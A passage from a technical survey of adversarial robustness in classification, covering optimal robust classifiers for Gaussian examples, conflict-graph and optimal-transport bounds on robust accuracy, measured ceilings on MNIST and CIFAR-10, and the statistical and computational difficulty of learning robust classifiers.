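| Radius r | Least robust error, Q(1 − r) |
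|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

The Bayes optimal threshold is also r-optimal up to r = 1, so robustness requires no loss of accuracy until then. At r = 1 the adversary can make the classes identical, so for r ≥ 1 the constant classifiers are optimal, with a robust error of 1/2. Frank shows that the optimum is unique up to degeneracy only below r = 1.

In more than one dimension, the optimal classifier depends on the metric used to measure perturbations. Let the class means be (2, 0.4) and (−2, −0.4), with independent features of variance 1, and let the adversary change each feature by up to r = 0.5. The Bayes optimal classifier predicts 1 when 2x₁ + 0.4x₂ > 0. Its ordinary error is Q(√(2² + 0.4²)) = Q(2.04), or 0.021.

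Under attack, a linear rule that predicts 1 when w·x > 0 has a robust error of

$$Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-r\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where μ is the mean for label 1 and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The subtracted term appears because the adversary's best move is to shift every feature by r in the harmful direction. For the Bayes rule this gives Q((4.16 − 1.2)/2.04) = Q(1.45), or 0.073.

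If the adversary moves label 1 inputs by (−0.5, −0.4) and label 0 inputs by (0.5, 0.4), the means become (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so no classifier can have a robust error below Q(1.5), or 0.067. The rule that predicts 1 when x₁ > 0 ignores the second feature and has exactly this robust error, so it is optimal. Its ordinary error is Q(2), or 0.023.

The second feature is useful without an adversary, but its two means are only 0.8 apart, so the adversary can bring them together by moving each class by 0.4, which is within its limit. The same argument applies to any number of independent features with variance 1. If a feature has mean μᵢ for label 1, its optimal weight has the sign of μᵢ and magnitude |μᵢ| − r, or is zero if |μᵢ| is at most r. If r is at least as large as every |μᵢ|, no useful features remain and constant classifiers are optimal.

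Bhagoji and colleagues prove a more general result, for any shared covariance and any closed, convex and symmetric set of permitted changes. The lowest possible robust error is Q(α), where α is half the distance between the means, measured relative to the spread of the data, after the adversary has moved them as close together as the permitted changes allow.

With independent features of equal variance, an ℓ2 adversary brings the two classes closest together by moving points along the line between their means. The Bayes optimal rule therefore stays optimal until the perturbation radius is large enough for the means to meet. This example supports Bhagoji and colleagues' explanation that non-robust features arise from a mismatch between the adversary's metric and the shape of the data.

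### What robustness costs in accuracy

In the two-feature example, the optimal rule has a robust error about 0.007 lower than the Bayes rule's and an ordinary error about 0.002 higher. If the adversary attacks a randomly chosen share of inputs, the optimal rule makes fewer errors overall once that share exceeds about 24%.

Many weak features make the difference much larger. If 25 independent features, each with means 0.4 and −0.4, replace the second feature, together they lower the Bayes rule's ordinary error to Q(2.83). But the adversary can shift all 25 at once, which raises the Bayes rule's robust error to Q(0.71). The optimal rule ignores all 25, so its errors are the same as before.

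The two classifiers can also differ when the classes have unequal variances. In another example from Frank, both classes are Gaussian with mean zero, and label 1 has the smaller variance. The optimal classifier predicts 1 on an interval from −b to b. If the classes are equally likely and have standard deviations of 1 and 2, b is 1.36 at r = 0 and 2.35 at r = 0.5, so each endpoint moves outward by almost twice the radius.

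| Example, r = 0.5 | Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong and one weak feature | Bayes optimal | 0.021 | 0.073 |
| | r-optimal | 0.023 | 0.067 |
| One strong and 25 weak features | Bayes optimal | 0.002 | 0.240 |
| | r-optimal | 0.023 | 0.067 |
| Same mean, different spreads | Bayes optimal | 0.339 | 0.519 |
| | r-optimal | 0.389 | 0.455 |

In the last example, the Bayes optimal classifier does worse under attack than a constant classifier, whose robust error would be 0.5. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, derive optimal classifiers for several one-dimensional families, including Gaussian, uniform and triangular classes. They too find that the optimal boundary can be sensitive to the radius.

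Frank bounds the loss of accuracy for inputs on a line. Suppose the Bayes optimal and r-optimal classifiers each label M intervals 1, corresponding boundaries are within r of each other, and neither density exceeds K. Their ordinary errors then differ by at most 4rMK. This bound can be very loose. In the example with sloping densities, it is 0.53 at r = 0.2, while the actual difference is r²/36, or about 0.001. The difference is small because the boundary moves by only r/3, through inputs whose labels are almost equally likely.

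### As the radius shrinks

Morris and Murray write the part of robust error that comes from correct but vulnerable predictions as r times a kind of perimeter. As r tends to zero, this perimeter approaches the usual boundary length, weighted by the density of the data, so an adversary with a small radius acts like a penalty on long boundaries. Earlier work cited by Morris and colleagues shows that if several Bayes optimal classifiers exist, the r-optimal classifiers approach one with the shortest weighted boundary.

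That earlier work measured convergence by the volume of the region where two classifiers disagree. A long, thin spike can have almost no volume and still reach far from the Bayes boundary. Morris and Murray rule out such spikes within any bounded part of the space by proving convergence in Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other.

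Under further conditions, they bounded this distance by a constant times r^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of dimensions. The bound is almost useless when d is large. If d is 784, the number of pixels in a small image, and the constant is 1, r must be 10⁻⁷⁸⁶ for the bound to reach 0.1.

In October 2026, Morris, Murray and Stinson proved rates of r for a smooth boundary and √r for one with corners. The exponents do not depend on d, and the constant factors typically grow only polynomially with d. A rough calculation in the plane explains both rates. Cutting off a corner to a depth D shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to D, which reduces robust error by an amount proportional to rD. It also mislabels an area proportional to D², where the difference between the class densities is proportional to D, so it adds error proportional to D³. The reduction and the increase balance when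 D² is proportional to r, so D is proportional to √r. On a smooth curve, moving the boundary shortens it much less, and the two balance at a distance proportional to r.

The theorem has several conditions:

- Both class densities are continuous, and near the Bayes boundary they change at a limited rate.
- Their difference grows at least in proportion to the distance from that boundary.
- The total density is positive everywhere.
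- For the faster rate, the boundary is smooth in a sense that depends on the metric. For ℓ∞, some shapes with corners qualify, including squares aligned with the axes.

The third condition excludes r-separated classes, because the space between them contains no data. The Bayes optimal classifier can label that space any way, so the r-optimal classifier has no single boundary to approach. The rates are therefore informative mainly about overlapping classes, rather than the well-separated data for which robust classification is easiest.

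The two-feature Gaussian example meets the conditions. At r = 0.1 the optimal weights are 1.9 and 0.3, so the ratio of the second weight to the first is 0.16, compared with 0.2 in the Bayes rule. The ordinary errors of the two classifiers differ by less than 0.0001.

Morris and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version, which assumes that both classes have densities above some positive level throughout a bounded region. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the faster rate then requires slightly more than r^(−2d) examples, which is more than 10²⁰ for r = 0.1 in ten dimensions.

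## Conflicting points and the ceiling on robust accuracy

For most real problems nobody knows the class densities, so we cannot solve for the optimal boundary as in the examples above. But if we treat the n labelled points of a data set as the whole distribution, each with probability 1/n, finding the best possible astuteness becomes a counting problem. The answer is a ceiling that no classifier can exceed on those points.

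### The conflict graph

Two examples conflict if they have different labels and their perturbation balls overlap, which in any norm means that they are at most 2r apart. The conflict graph has a vertex for each example and an edge between each conflicting pair. Yang and colleagues used this graph for adversarial pruning, and Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) used it to compute limits on robustness in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*.

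No two examples that a classifier gets right throughout their balls can conflict, for the same reason that robust regions must be more than 2r apart. These examples therefore form an independent set, a set of vertices with no edges between them.

For any independent set, a classifier can also be robustly correct on every example in the set by predicting each example's label throughout its ball. The best astuteness is therefore the size of the largest independent set divided by n.

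It is often easier to count the examples left out. At least one end of every edge must be among them, which makes them a vertex cover. So for deterministic classifiers,

$$\text{best astuteness on the sample}=1-\frac{\text{size of the smallest vertex cover}}{n}.$$

### Matchings and König's theorem

Suppose r = 0.5 and the data are six points on a line, with negatives at 0, 1 and 2.2 and positives at 1.3, 3 and 4. Points with different labels are in conflict if they are at most 1 apart, which gives three conflicts:

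| Negative | Positive | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 2.2 | 3 | 0.8 |

A matching is a set of edges that share no endpoints. The edges 1–1.3 and 2.2–3 form a matching of size two. Any classifier fails on at least one endpoint of each edge, and the two edges have different endpoints, so every classifier fails on at least two of the six points. In general, a vertex cover needs a separate vertex for each edge of a matching, so it can't be smaller than the matching.

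With two classes, the conflict graph is bipartite, meaning that its vertices fall into two groups and every edge runs between the groups. By König's theorem, the smallest vertex cover of any bipartite graph has as many vertices as the largest matching has edges.

The proof builds the cover from a largest matching. Walks start at every negative that has no partner in the matching, and these starting points count as reached. The walks can follow any edge from a negative to a positive, but only the matching edge from a positive back to a negative. The cover consists of the negatives that no walk reaches and the positives that some walk reaches.

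This set covers every edge, because every neighbour of a marked negative is also marked. If the edge between a marked negative and a positive is outside the matching, the walk can cross it to the positive. If the edge is in the matching, the walk must have reached the negative through that positive.

The cover is also no larger than the matching. Every unmarked negative has a partner, because negatives without partners are starting points and so are marked. Every marked positive has a partner too. Otherwise the walk to it would begin and end with edges outside the matching, and we could enlarge the matching by removing the walk's matched edges and adding its unmatched ones. For example, if we had matched only 1.3 with 2.2, the walk 1, 1.3, 2.2, 3 would let us replace that one edge with two. The partner of a marked positive is a marked negative, which is not in the cover, so each matching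 edge contains at most one point of the cover.

In the six-point example, 0 is the only negative without a partner. It has no conflicts, so the walk ends there and the cover consists of the other two negatives, 1 and 2.2. The ceiling is therefore 4/6. A threshold at 0.65 reaches it by classifying 0, 1.3, 3 and 4 correctly throughout their balls. Leaving out 1.3 and 2.2, or 1.3 and 3, would also leave four points with no conflicts among them.

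Vos and Verwer (2022), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, prove the ceiling this way and recommend computing it before any experiment. A comparison of learning methods reveals little if r is so small that the adversary makes no difference, or so large that the best model is constant.

### Whole distributions

For a whole distribution, pairs of points become pairs of probability masses. Bhagoji and colleagues showed in 2019 that optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible, then gives the least robust error. Suppose the two classes are equally likely. Let moving mass from a point x of one class to a point x′ of the other cost

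$$c(x,x')=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } B(x,r) \text{ and } B(x',r) \text{ overlap},\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A transport plan pairs all the mass of one class with all the mass of the other, and its cost is the share of pairs whose balls do not overlap. If C is the lowest cost of any plan, then

$$\text{least robust error}=\frac{1-C}{2}.$$

The matching argument proves one direction. In a share 1 − C of the pairs, the adversary can move both members to the same point, where the classifier can be right about only one of them. Its robust error is therefore at least (1 − C)/2.

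The other direction uses Kantorovich duality in place of König's theorem. Consider pairs of functions f and g for which g(x′) − f(x) never exceeds c(x, x′). The lowest transport cost equals the maximum, over all such pairs, of the average of g over the second class minus the average of f over the first. Any classifier gives such a pair. Let g be 1 where the classifier is robustly correct on the second class and 0 elsewhere, and let f be 0 where it is robustly correct on the first class and 1 elsewhere. The constraint could fail only if the classifier were robustly correct on two points, one from each class, with overlapping balls, which is impossible. The difference between the averages is one minus twice the robust error. Bhagoji and colleagues complete the proof by showing that some classifier reaches the maximum.

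For the six points, the minimum-cost plan pairs 1 with 1.3 and 2.2 with 3 at cost 0, and 0 with 4 at cost 1. So C is 1/3, and the minimum robust error is again 1/3, or two of the six points.

### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, the formula with the smallest vertex cover still holds for deterministic classifiers, but the conflict graph is no longer bipartite, so König's theorem doesn't apply. Finding the largest independent set in a general graph is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

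Random predictions can also raise the best astuteness. In the earlier example of three points whose balls overlap in pairs but have no point common to all three, coin tosses raised it from 1/3 to 1/2. If the three balls did share a point, the adversary could move every input there, and randomness would not help. The conflict graph is the same triangle in both cases, so the graph alone does not determine whether randomness helps.

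Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*, therefore use a conflict hypergraph. Its hyperedges can join more than two vertices, and each one is a set of examples from different classes whose balls all share at least one point. Let q_v be the probability that the classifier is right on example v under the worst attack, and let p_v be the probability of that example. The best astuteness is the solution of a linear program:

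$$\max_q \sum_v p_v q_v \quad\text{subject to } q_v\ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{v\in e} q_v\le 1 \text{ for every hyperedge } e.$$

The constraint holds because the adversary can move every example in e to the same point, where the classifier's probabilities for the different labels add up to at most 1. For the triangle without a common point, the best astuteness is 1/2 or the probability of the most probable example, whichever is larger. Coin tosses therefore help only if every example has a probability below 1/2. If the triangle has a common point, the best astuteness is the probability of the most probable example.

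In ℓ2, several balls of radius r share a point exactly when their centres fit inside a single ball of radius r. Three centres at the corners of an equilateral triangle conflict pairwise if the sides are at most 2r, but their balls all share a point only if the sides are at most about 1.73r.

In ℓ∞ the balls are boxes, and boxes that overlap in pairs always share a point, so the coin-toss triangle cannot occur. Randomness can still help. Suppose five equally likely points form a ring, each conflicting only with its two neighbours, which is possible with three classes. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of the five points, for an astuteness of 40%, while tossing coins in the overlaps gives 50%.

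These cases seem to matter little at the radii researchers normally use. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million three-way and 10 million four-way hyperedges at an ℓ2 radius of 3. Adding them to the linear program did not change the answer. In their three-class problems, three-way hyperedges mattered only when the minimum robust error was above about 0.4. Including hyperedges also makes the program much slower to solve. At radius 4, the program with ordinary edges took about three minutes, the one with three-way hyperedges took nearly three hours, and the one with four-way hyperedges did not finish within a day.

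### Other losses

Neural networks usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, which equals −log q when the network gives the true label probability q. The possible values of q depend only on the conflicts, so switching to cross-entropy changes the objective but not the constraints. For two classes, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) minimize the average of −log q_v, where q_v is the probability given to the true label of example v.

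In the six-point example, cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier gives the true label probability 1/2 at each of the four conflicting points and probability 1 at the other two. This minimum is (4/6) log 2, or about 0.46. The minimum robust error, 1/3, is also a lower bound on cross-entropy, but a looser one.

In October 2025, García Trillos and García Trillos extended the method to any number of classes and to a wide range of convex losses. They treat the quadratic loss separately, as well as a family that includes both robust error and cross-entropy:

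$$\ell_\alpha(q)=\frac{1-q^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}.$$

At α = 0 the loss is 1 − q, the probability of an error, and as α approaches 1 it becomes −log q, the cross-entropy. For α between 0 and 1, the loss at every q increases with α. A lower bound that is easy to compute at a small α is therefore also a lower bound on the cross-entropy.

They tried this on 200 MNIST images of the handwritten digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. For large ℓ∞ radii, their solver did not converge within the step limit for cross-entropy, but it did for α = 0.75, which gives a tighter bound than robust error does.

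### Measured ceilings

In 2019 Bhagoji and colleagues computed the ceiling for distinguishing class 3 from class 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (where the two classes are cats and horses). In ℓ∞ the results were almost trivial. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which are greyscale, the ceiling was nearly always 100% until the radius reached 0.5, where it fell to 50%. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so at that radius the adversary can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

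In ℓ2 the ceiling falls more gradually. The table gives the ceilings that the papers state in figures, with errors converted to astuteness.

| Data | Metric | Radius | Ceiling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | ℓ∞ | up to 0.2 | 100% | Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | ℓ2 | up to about 4 | 100% | Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021 |
| MNIST, digits 3 and 7 | ℓ2 | up to about 3 | 100% | Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021 |
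| MNIST, digits 1, 4 and 7 | ℓ2 | 2 | 99.6% | Dai and colleagues |
| Same | ℓ2 | 2.5 | 97.4% | Dai and colleagues |
| Same | ℓ2 | 3 | 89.0% | Dai and colleagues |
| Same | ℓ2 | 3.5 | 74.1% | Dai and colleagues |

The distances between classes explain where the decline begins. Dai and colleagues measured the average ℓ2 distance from an image to the nearest image of another class. For MNIST, this average ranges from 4.3 for the digit 1 to 7.1 for the digit 0, so many balls start to overlap at radii between about 2 and 3.5. For CIFAR-10, it ranges from 8.2 to 10.9. A few pairs of classes account for most of the loss, especially 4-9 and 7-9 in MNIST and bird-deer in CIFAR-10.

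The ceiling can be much lower on tabular data. Vos and Verwer scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and computed ℓ∞ ceilings. At radius 0.1, the adversary had no effect on the ceiling for the cylinder-bands data set. For blood-transfusion, the ceiling at that radius equaled the share of the majority class, so no classifier could do better than always predicting that class. The number of features may be one reason for the difference. In ℓ∞, two points cannot conflict if they differ by more than 2r in even one feature, so conflicts tend to be rarer when there are many features.

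### Class separations

If the closest pair of differently labelled examples is more than 2r apart, the conflict graph has no edges and the ceiling is 100%. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured this separation in ℓ∞ for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of a large photograph collection). The last column, half the training separation, is the radius at which conflicts begin.

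| Data set | Usual attack radius | Smallest separation within training set | Smallest separation from test to training set | Conflicts begin at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few bad examples. SVHN contains one image that appears twice with different labels and another that is mostly noise. Yang and colleagues removed these three examples out of 73,257. The duplicates conflict at every radius, including zero, so the smallest separation in the raw data is 0. But removing three examples can raise the ceiling by at most 3/73,257, or about 0.004 percentage points. The ceiling is therefore a much better summary than the smallest separation, which a single mislabelled image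 can reduce to 0.

Yang and colleagues also prove that an r-separated distribution has a classifier with an astuteness of 1. This classifier assigns each input to the class whose set of possible inputs is closest. An input moved by at most r from its own class is still more than r from every other class. They conclude that these data sets do not require a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

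### The gap to trained networks

Networks fall far short of these ceilings. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on 98 of its CIFAR-10 models, published between 2018 and 2024. The leaderboard tests these models at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, where the training-set ceiling is 100%. Conflicts begin only at a radius more than three times as large.

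*Auto-ART* (2026) gives March 2026 figures for some of these networks. One, from 2021, has an ordinary accuracy of 88.74% and a robust accuracy of 66.10%, so it misclassifies about 11% of test images without an attack and another 23% under attack. Its true robust accuracy may be lower, as with any score based on attacks. Newer networks have probably surpassed it.

A network can score poorly on test data because it fails to fit its training data or because it fails to generalize from them. Dai and colleagues isolated the first problem by measuring robust error on the training images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of planes, birds and ships using TRADES, which penalizes changes of prediction near each example. At an ℓ2 radius where the lowest possible error was close to 0, the network's error was about 0.6, compared with 0.67 for random guessing among the three classes.

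Larger networks reduced the error slightly at radius 1 but generally not at larger radii. Dai and colleagues also removed the training images that even the optimal classifier cannot get fully right. At radius 3, this raised the error on the full training set from 0.57 to 0.64.

Certified models, which come with a proof that no permitted change alters their predictions, also have higher error than the minimum possible. In the same paper, the best certified error for MNIST is 0.27 at an ℓ2 radius of 1.52 and 0.44 at radius 2. For CIFAR-10 it is 0.6 at radius 1 and 0.8 at radius 2. Dai and colleagues put the minimum at 0 in all four cases, although their own results for digits 1, 4 and 7 imply that it is slightly above 0 for MNIST at radius 2.

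The gap is smaller with two classes and cross-entropy. On two classes of Fashion-MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 5, the lowest possible cross-entropy on the training set is 0.401. Bhagoji and colleagues reached 0.451 with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked versions of its examples. On small tabular data sets, Vos and Verwer found that the best decision trees with one or two levels of tests sometimes came close to the ceiling on the training data. A large gap is therefore not inevitable, and the next section covers why it arises.

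### Why a sample's ceiling can be too high

Suppose inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions and a fair coin decides every label. The classes overlap completely, so no classifier can have an astuteness above 1/2 at any radius. But if we draw 1,000 points from each class, they will be so sparse that the closest pair with different labels is typically between 9 and 10 apart in ℓ2. The sample's ceiling therefore stays at 100% until r is nearly 5.

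On average, a sample's ceiling is at least as high as the best astuteness on the whole distribution. The r-optimal classifier is robustly correct on a share of the sample that, on average, equals its astuteness, and the best classifier for the sample does at least as well. The average ceiling never rises as the sample grows, because any classifier for the larger sample can also be used on its subsets.

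Bhagoji and colleagues confirmed this in 2021 with simulated Gaussian classes, for which they could calculate the true limit on cross-entropy. The limits estimated from samples were too optimistic, and the gap grew with the number of dimensions.

Real images show the same effect of sample size. For the digits 1, 4 and 7 at an ℓ2 radius of 3, Dai and colleagues found a ceiling of 91.2% with 1,000 training images per class and 89.0% with the full training set. The ceiling was still falling at the full training set, so it could be lower still for all possible images of these digits.

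Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the separation they measured does not prove that the underlying distributions are separated. They argue that any very similar images from different classes must be too rare to appear in the test sets, so high robust accuracy on those sets should still be possible. This argument is reasonable for pairs with one image in the test set and one in the training set, which they measured directly. But in high dimensions, finding no close pairs in a sample is weak evidence about the distribution, as the coin-toss example shows. A sample ceiling well below 100% is more informative, because the ceiling for the whole distribution is probably at least as low.

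## Why the optimal classifier is hard to learn

The ceilings in the previous section show that a highly robust classifier often exists, at least for the training data. A learning algorithm still has to find one that works on new inputs, using only a sample from the distribution. It can fail because its method converges to the wrong classifier, the sample is too small or the computation too slow, a low training loss does not guarantee a low robust error, or the model is too small to represent a robust classifier.

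### Nearest neighbours approach the wrong classifier

As the sample size n grows, the accuracy of k-nearest neighbours approaches that of the Bayes optimal classifier, provided k also grows but more slowly than n. Wang and colleagues found that k matters much more for the method's robustness than for its accuracy.

If k stays fixed, the robustness radius shrinks to zero at every input x whose label is uncertain, as long as the inputs have a density and the label probability η is continuous near x. As n grows, any small ball around x fills up with training points and so contains many separate groups of k neighbours. Each group has some chance of a majority for either label. With enough groups, both majorities will almost certainly occur, so an adversary can change the prediction by moving the input to a group with the opposite majority.

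A little label noise can therefore reduce astuteness to almost nothing while barely affecting accuracy. Suppose label 1 has probability 0.9 at every input. As the training set grows, the accuracy of 1-nearest neighbour approaches 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but its astuteness approaches 0 at any positive radius. A classifier that always predicts 1 has an astuteness of 0.9.

A larger k averages out the noise. Wang and colleagues prove that if k is at least of order √(dn log n), where d is the number of dimensions, k-nearest neighbours becomes robust wherever the Bayes optimal classifier is robust. With so many neighbours, the average label in every ball of k training points is close to its expected value, so the adversary can't find a group whose labels are misleading by chance.

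Such a k is too large to use. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images and 784 pixels, √(dn log n) is about 22,700 before any constant factors, which is more than a third of the training set. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a smaller k would be enough.

Even if it were, the method would still approach the Bayes optimal classifier, which can itself be fragile. In the earlier oscillating example, the Bayes optimal classifier has astuteness 0, while a constant classifier has astuteness 1/2. Nearest neighbours therefore fails whether k is small or large.

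### Robustness can require more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) describe a problem where one training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier but not a robust one. The two classes are equally likely Gaussians with means θ and −θ, where θ has length √d. Every feature has a standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4), and the adversary can change each feature by up to r.

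The learner flips the sign of every example from the second class, averages all the examples, and uses the average w as the weights of a linear classifier. With standard deviation σ, the earlier formula for the robust error of a linear rule becomes

$$Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta-r\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right).$$

For example, let d = 10,000, σ = 5 and r = 0.25, with every feature of θ equal to 1 or −1. After one example, the ordinary error is typically below 0.001 but the robust error is about 0.5, no better than a constant classifier's. After two examples the robust error is about 0.07, and after ten it is below one in a billion.

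The difference comes from the errors in the weights, each with a standard deviation of σ/√n. On an ordinary input, these errors largely cancel when we add up the features. But the adversary chooses the direction of each change, so it can make every error count against the classifier. When the errors dominate the weights, r‖w‖₁ is about 0.8rdσ/√n, while w·θ is about d. So n must exceed some multiple of r²σ², which is of order r²√d.

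Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant times r²√d examples, or one example if that is larger, is enough for r up to 1/4. They also prove that no learning method can do much better. If θ is random and n is below a constant times r²√d/log d, any method's expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2.

This gap depends on the data. In the paper's second model, every feature is 1 or −1 and agrees with a fixed pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers can again need about √d examples, ignoring logarithms. But first rounding each feature to 1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is enough again. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, and adding a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed.

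The same paper reports a CIFAR-10 network that, under attack, classified every training image correctly but only 47% of test images. Its accuracy on unperturbed test images was 87%. A shortage of data would explain this result, but so would a training method that generalizes badly.

### Some classes require a learner to go outside them

Learning theorists usually ask how many examples a learner needs to do almost as well as the best classifier in a given class H, whatever the data distribution. The standard measure of the size of H is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For ordinary accuracy, if the VC dimension is finite, the learner can succeed by picking the classifier in H with the fewest training errors.

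The robust version of this rule, robust empirical risk minimization, picks the classifier in H with the lowest robust error on the sample. Adversarial training approximates it. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that robust empirical risk minimization can fail even when H has VC dimension 1 and contains a perfectly robust classifier. So can every other proper learner, meaning one that must choose its answer from H.

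The construction starts with 3m points, all labeled 1, whose balls do not overlap. For each choice of m of these points, H contains a classifier that predicts 1 everywhere except at one point in each of the m chosen balls. No two classifiers share any of these exceptional points.

The data are spread evenly over 2m of the points, and the learner doesn't know which. One member of H has its exceptions in the other m balls, so it is perfectly robust. After m examples, the learner can rule out classifiers with exceptions in the balls it has seen. But any remaining classifier has m exceptions among the unseen balls, and on average at least half of these are in balls around the 2m points. The expected robust error is therefore at least 1/4. Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for every m into a single class that no proper learner can learn robustly, however large the sample.

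A constant classifier would solve the problem, but it isn't in H. An improper learner may output any classifier, including a majority vote of members of H. In this example, the majority vote of any three different members is 1 everywhere, because no two of them share an exceptional point.

Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension, but their bound on the sample size could be exponential in that dimension. In August 2026 Montasser, in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, made the bound linear with a simple voting method. It applies robust empirical risk minimization to many random resamples of the data and takes the majority vote of the results. A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that a similar vote needs no more examples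 than ordinary learning does in the worst case, up to constant factors. Their result also covers the case where no member of H is perfectly robust. To come within ε of the best robust error in H with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have on the order of

$$\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, where v is the VC dimension.

This is consistent with the Gaussian result. For linear classifiers v is about d, so the worst case requires on the order of d examples with or without an adversary. The Gaussian problem is easier, so the number of examples it needs can rise from one for accuracy to about √d for robustness without exceeding the worst case.

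Voting also requires extra computation. The number of resamples in Montasser's method is proportional to the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of points and classifiers swapped. It can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1 for a class of VC dimension v. Montasser proves that some classes need that many runs of robust empirical risk minimization, however many examples are available. For linear classifiers, the dual VC dimension equals the VC dimension, so the extra computation is modest.

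### Learning with tolerance

The exceptional points in the construction are isolated, so a slightly weaker goal makes them easier to remove. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) compares the learner's robust error at radius r with the lowest robust error in H at the larger radius (1 + γ)r. If some member of H is perfectly robust at the larger radius, the paper's method finds a classifier with the lowest robust error there on the sample. It then gives each input the majority label of that classifier within distance γr, and isolated points cannot affect this vote because they have no volume.

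The number of examples needed is linear in the VC dimension, but it also grows with the number of input dimensions and with log(1/γ). Montasser's later bound removes the dependence on both and needs no tolerance. Tolerance still has the advantage that the learner runs robust empirical risk minimization once instead of many times. Ashtiani and colleagues show that even with tolerance, proper learning can still fail for any γ.

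All these guarantees compare the learner with the best classifier in H. The r-optimal classifier is the best of all classifiers, and the class of all classifiers on a continuous space has infinite VC dimension. The guarantees therefore help only if H contains a classifier close to the r-optimal one.

### Computation

*The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) shows that finding a robust linear classifier can take a very long time even with enough data. In the paper's setting, every feature lies between −1 and 1, and the adversary can change each one by up to r. The learner only has to find a classifier whose robust error at a radius slightly below r is at most 1.5 times the lowest robust error of any linear classifier at r, plus ε.

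Even so, the running time must grow roughly as d^(c/r²) for some constant c. The proof assumes the randomized Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which even approximate solutions to the logic problem 3SAT take exponential time once the approximation has to be close enough. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give an algorithm with a running time of this form. At r = 0.1 the exponent is on the order of 100, although the number of examples grows only with log d. An ℓ2 adversary is easier to handle, with a running time exponential in 1/r² but polynomial in d.

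The result applies to proper learners and to data where no linear classifier is perfectly robust. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that if a perfectly robust one exists, known algorithms find it in polynomial time. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) points out that even without an adversary, learning linear classifiers is already intractable when the label noise can be arbitrary.

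Assumptions about the inputs make learning easier. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives an improper algorithm for a family of distributions that includes Gaussians, with a running time of about d^(1/ε²), matching that of the best ordinary algorithm. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (November 2026) extends the comparison from linear classifiers to any classifier with few inputs near its decision boundary.

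Other results show that robustness itself can make learning hard. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) studies classifiers that predict from the sign of a quadratic polynomial. Learning one robustly at the full radius is computationally hard, even if a perfectly robust one exists and the learner is allowed any constant error below 1/4.

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task where a linear classifier is accurate and a few examples contain enough information to find a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm in the statistical query model can find one. In that model, the learner gets estimated averages instead of individual examples. A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), replaces the restriction to statistical query algorithms with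 a standard cryptographic assumption. Diakonikolas and colleagues call such tasks artificial. The two papers prove that hard cases exist, but give little reason to think that image recognition is one of them.

### Minimizing an adversarial loss

Gradient descent cannot minimize robust error directly, because a count of mistakes has zero slope almost everywhere. Adversarial training uses a smoother loss instead. The model gives each input a score f(x) and predicts 1 where the score is positive. Training then minimizes the average worst loss in each ball,

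$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x'\in B(x,r)}\phi\big(s\,f(x')\big)\Big],$$

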